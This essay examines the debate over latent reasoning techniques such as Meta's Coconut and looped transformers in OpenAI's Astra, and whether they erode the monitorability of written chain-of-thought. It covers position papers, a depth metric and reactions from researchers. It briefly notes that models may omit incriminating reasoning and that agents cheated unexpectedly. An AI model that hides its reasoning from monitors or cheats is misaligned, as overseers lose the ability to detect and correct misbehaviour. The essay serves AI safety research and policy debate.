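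Biddulph's remaining premise was that the clear benefit of latent reasoning was efficiency, since Coconut had done worse in maths and better only on two artificial logic tests. He was less confident that this would last. School maths rarely requires trying several approaches, but scientific research often does, and some reasoning, such as rotating a shape in one's mind, is hard to put into words. If latent reasoning became much better than written reasoning, he expected it would be hard to stop companies from using it.

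He mainly recommended not using continuous thoughts. He asked people at AI companies to argue against them, pointing out that models which reason in English are also easier to train and debug. He suggested that governments could encourage readable reasoning by law, preferably before companies had invested in the alternative. He was also reluctant to do safety research on making Coconut easier to interpret, because a small improvement might encourage companies to adopt it.

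Biddulph judged a named technique. He did not say that Meta should have kept the paper private, and he did not estimate what publishing it had changed.

*Reflections on Neuralese* similarly recommends keeping latent reasoning out of the most advanced models, because people would lose nearly all their ability to interpret the models' reasoning. In a footnote, its author declines to list the technique's practical limits, citing a personal policy of not pointing out ways to improve leading models unless there is a worthwhile safety benefit. The author therefore avoided an attention hazard while still giving a verdict, which shows that someone can say a direction is bad without explaining how to make it work.

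### Doubts about whether it mattered

One commenter under Biddulph's post thought that latent reasoning was hard to get working, because the idea was obvious yet nobody seemed to have had convincing results with it. The commenter also read Coconut's scores as evidence against the idea. Another had looked for a successful replication and found none, but *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has since reproduced Coconut on GPT-2 and on two newer models, the larger of which has about four billion parameters. These models are still tiny compared with the leading ones, so the result shows that other people can train such systems but not that companies would want to.

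A third commenter, who worked with people who had started developing similar methods before Meta, at first saw little point in personal restraint. The commenter reasoned that people who avoid a technique because it adds to the danger are too few and too poorly coordinated to change what the field does. A few months later, the commenter had moved towards a simpler rule that someone who is unsure should at least not use complicated arguments about collective action to justify developing the technique.

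Another LessWrong writer argued that latent reasoning might be safer, but put the chance that this main point was wrong at about 80%. The writer expected written reasoning to become unreliable anyway, because training a model to produce certain answers also affects how it writes its reasoning. If one continuous thought contains a whole idea, researchers might find it easier to decode than a string of words that no longer mean what they appear to mean. The writer said the weakest point in this argument was that one continuous thought may mix several ideas. A commenter added that most of a model's computation already happens between its layers and never reaches the text, so researchers will have to learn to read internal numbers either way.

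Later experiments give this view limited support. Some commenters on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong analysis from September 2026, had worked with a related kind of model that repeats some of its layers. They could turn its intermediate states into tokens, and one had expected such models to be easier to interpret than standard ones. But each state yielded only a single token, which is much less informative than a coherent paragraph of reasoning.

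### What the position paper asked for

In July 2025 about forty researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement on written reasoning. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among the statement's endorsers.

The paper explains that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. To reason for longer, it has to write something down and read it back. On hard enough tasks, the written reasoning is therefore part of the computation, and people can usually understand it because the model learned to write from human text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still leave out incriminating reasoning, and that some dangerous actions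 need little reasoning.

They made three requests of the companies that build the most advanced models:

- develop standard tests of monitorability, meaning how well people or other AI systems can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning;
- publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the reports that accompany new models;
- take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

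As an example of the last request, they suggested that a company might consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor, and explain its decision in the system card if it released the model. They did not ask anyone to ban latent reasoning or stop publishing research on it. They also said a company might reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment, and warned that a firm promise to keep written reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

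Korbak and colleagues cited Coconut and a 2025 paper by Jonas Geiping and colleagues as examples of designs that might remove the need to reason in words. They said such models would lose the safety advantages of written reasoning, but did not call either paper harmful. They criticised a direction AI development might take and treated the two papers as evidence that it was technically possible. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which proposes a low-resource way to do some of the testing they wanted, also cites Coconut neutrally.

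The statement is milder than Biddulph's post. Professional incentives might explain this, since many signatories worked for companies that could one day want to use latent reasoning, and one worked at Meta. But forty people also had to agree on every sentence, and a group that size tends to drop its strongest claims wherever its members work.

### Astra and the looped transformer

The issue became practical at the start of September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used a looped transformer in its new model, Astra. A looped transformer passes each token through the same group of layers several times before producing the next one. Geiping and colleagues had described such a design. It hides less reasoning than Coconut could, because the extra computation ends when the model produces a token, whereas Coconut can carry its hidden state forward through any number of steps without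 producing one.

*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) collected the reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". Several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the method and take it further. *What is neuralese?*, a post written the day after the report, said that moving from readable reasoning to neuralese "seems very bad, with dubious benefits".

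Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the longest sequence of computations in the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed out that Pachocki had signed the 2025 statement, as had colleagues of Ryan Greenblatt, one of the people questioning OpenAI. Greenblatt had signed it too, so the argument over whether OpenAI had gone too far was between people who had agreed on what companies should measure.

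Greenblatt welcomed Pachocki's figure but asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops later. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gave some reason to doubt that companies would add more. An experimental model from early 2025 trained with up to 32 loops and ran with 64, but two later models used only four and two, and the one with two was the largest looped model so far. The benefit of looping is also uncertain. Kahn cited savings of 50% to 90% in computing power, whereas a commenter who had read the paper on the largest looped model put its advantage at about 30% in speed. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, doubted that looping deserved special concern, since reusing layers doesn't suppress written reasoning and a larger model would have the same effect.

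Kokotajlo, who had also signed the 2025 statement, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers one possible measure: the longest chain of computation that a system can perform without passing through readable text. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, hidden states of *d* numbers and a text of *n* tokens, the measure is roughly

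*L* × (4 log₂*d* + log₂*n* + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, 768 numbers and room for 1,024 tokens, so its depth is 12 × (40 + 10 + 17) = 804. Coconut multiplies this by the number of continuous thoughts, and six of them give about 4,800. Redwood Research found no openly available model with written reasoning above 17,000, so Coconut as Meta tested it hid a shorter chain of computation than the largest ordinary models can. The danger lies in scaling it up. A thousand continuous thoughts in a model with a depth of 17,000 would make 17 million.

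Redwood Research named Coconut and several later methods as ones whose internal steps should not count as readable text. It called scaled-up versions of one 2026 design "especially concerning", which is closer to a verdict on a particular paper than anything in the 2025 statement. But Redwood was objecting to what companies might build from the design, and did not say that publishing it was wrong.

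### Pachocki's essay

Pachocki (2026) gave a fuller account a few days later in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that OpenAI had recognised the potential of monitoring written reasoning when it first developed reasoning models. It hid the reasoning of its first such model from users mainly so that nobody would press the company to make the text look better. He also wrote that by September 2026 OpenAI could rely on written reasoning less than before, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported the same decline.

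He attributed the decline to three changes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and other work that developers have to supervise, they are better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* illustrates the last change. Without written reasoning, Astra could probably complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

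None of Pachocki's three causes is a new architecture. In the commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz complained that the essay did not mention looping, even to dismiss it. Redwood Research considered the cause of the decline unclear and thought architectural changes might have contributed significantly. If Pachocki is right, critics of latent reasoning would still be correct to object to it, but companies could avoid it completely and lose much of what those critics wanted to protect anyway.

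Pachocki hoped that new training methods could slow the decline, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training aimed at readability can make a model's reasoning easier to read. Researchers do not yet know how well the improvement survives further training. Pachocki also wrote that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress", citing RLHF as an example. He was much more critical of the overall pace of development than of any single technique, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

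### Why a verdict was possible here

Four features of latent reasoning might explain why people were willing to judge it. The table compares latent reasoning with Hyena, the efficient architecture that almost nobody judged, and with RLHF and language-model agents, whose effects researchers struggled to agree on.

| | Latent reasoning | Hyena | RLHF | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes an identifiable safeguard | yes, at large scale | no | disputed | no, according to Christiano |
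| Has a usable alternative | yes, written reasoning | yes, attention | partly, supervised fine-tuning | not for the same work |
| Was already well known | yes | yes, among specialists | yes | yes |
| Can be judged without estimating the speed of AI progress | mostly | no | no | only in part |

The loss of a safeguard seems to be the main reason researchers objected. Biddulph could point to a safeguard people were already using and explain how Coconut would remove it. RLHF's critics feared it would hide bad behaviour, but its defenders answered that it made the behaviour easier to study, so people could not agree on whether it removed a safeguard or created one. In 2023, agents seemed to offer more readable reasoning, although they later cheated in ways Christiano had not expected. The Astra dispute also supports this explanation. Pachocki said the hidden computation was at most about twice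 as deep as GPT-4's, which made the loss a matter of degree, and Greenblatt responded by asking how far OpenAI could increase that depth.

The objection was easy to accept because ordinary written reasoning had beaten Coconut in maths, so a company could refuse Coconut without giving up much. This can't explain the whole difference, because companies could also have kept using attention instead of Hyena. The lack of a sacrifice is also the feature most likely to change. If latent reasoning begins to save most of the cost of running a model, critics will be asking companies to give up something valuable, as Oliver was when he argued that safety researchers should not have developed RLHF.

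Meta had released both the paper and the code, so researchers could safely discuss latent reasoning in public. But all four techniques were public when people discussed them, so publicity doesn't explain why people gave clearer verdicts on latent reasoning than on the others. Publicity may still be necessary for researchers to speak, but nobody can check whether some have noticed an obscure technique that would remove a safeguard and decided to say nothing.

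Critics of latent reasoning also did not need to estimate how many weeks sooner it would bring powerful AI. Judging Hyena depends almost entirely on how much it speeds up AI, and Christiano and Oliver's dispute over RLHF was largely about the same question. A critic of Coconut can say that losing readable reasoning is bad whether powerful AI arrives early or late. Critics still have to do some forecasting, because the loss matters less if written reasoning is about to fail as a safeguard anyway, as the writer who defended latent reasoning believed. But that forecast is about one safeguard, and researchers can test how well it works on each new model.

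A verdict doesn't strictly require these features. Christiano defended RLHF and tentatively judged agents to be good on balance, though he was defending his own work in the first case and advising an organisation in the second. The features better explain why many people reached a similar conclusion about latent reasoning and could state it without numbers. Even then, they judged the technique and companies' use of it, not whether Meta's paper itself did harm. The paper may have done very little harm, since the idea was obvious and other people were already working on it.

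A single case, chosen because researchers objected, can't show that these features generally lead to objections. Prefix Sliding, another technique Kahn describes, would be a useful comparison. It saves computing power by keeping the user's request and the most recent few thousand tokens of reasoning while discarding much of what came between. Kahn lists it among the methods that can destroy part of the chain of thought, but a company could save the text before the model discards it. If researchers object because a safeguard is lost, they should object much less to Prefix Sliding than to Coconut, provided that companies keep those records.
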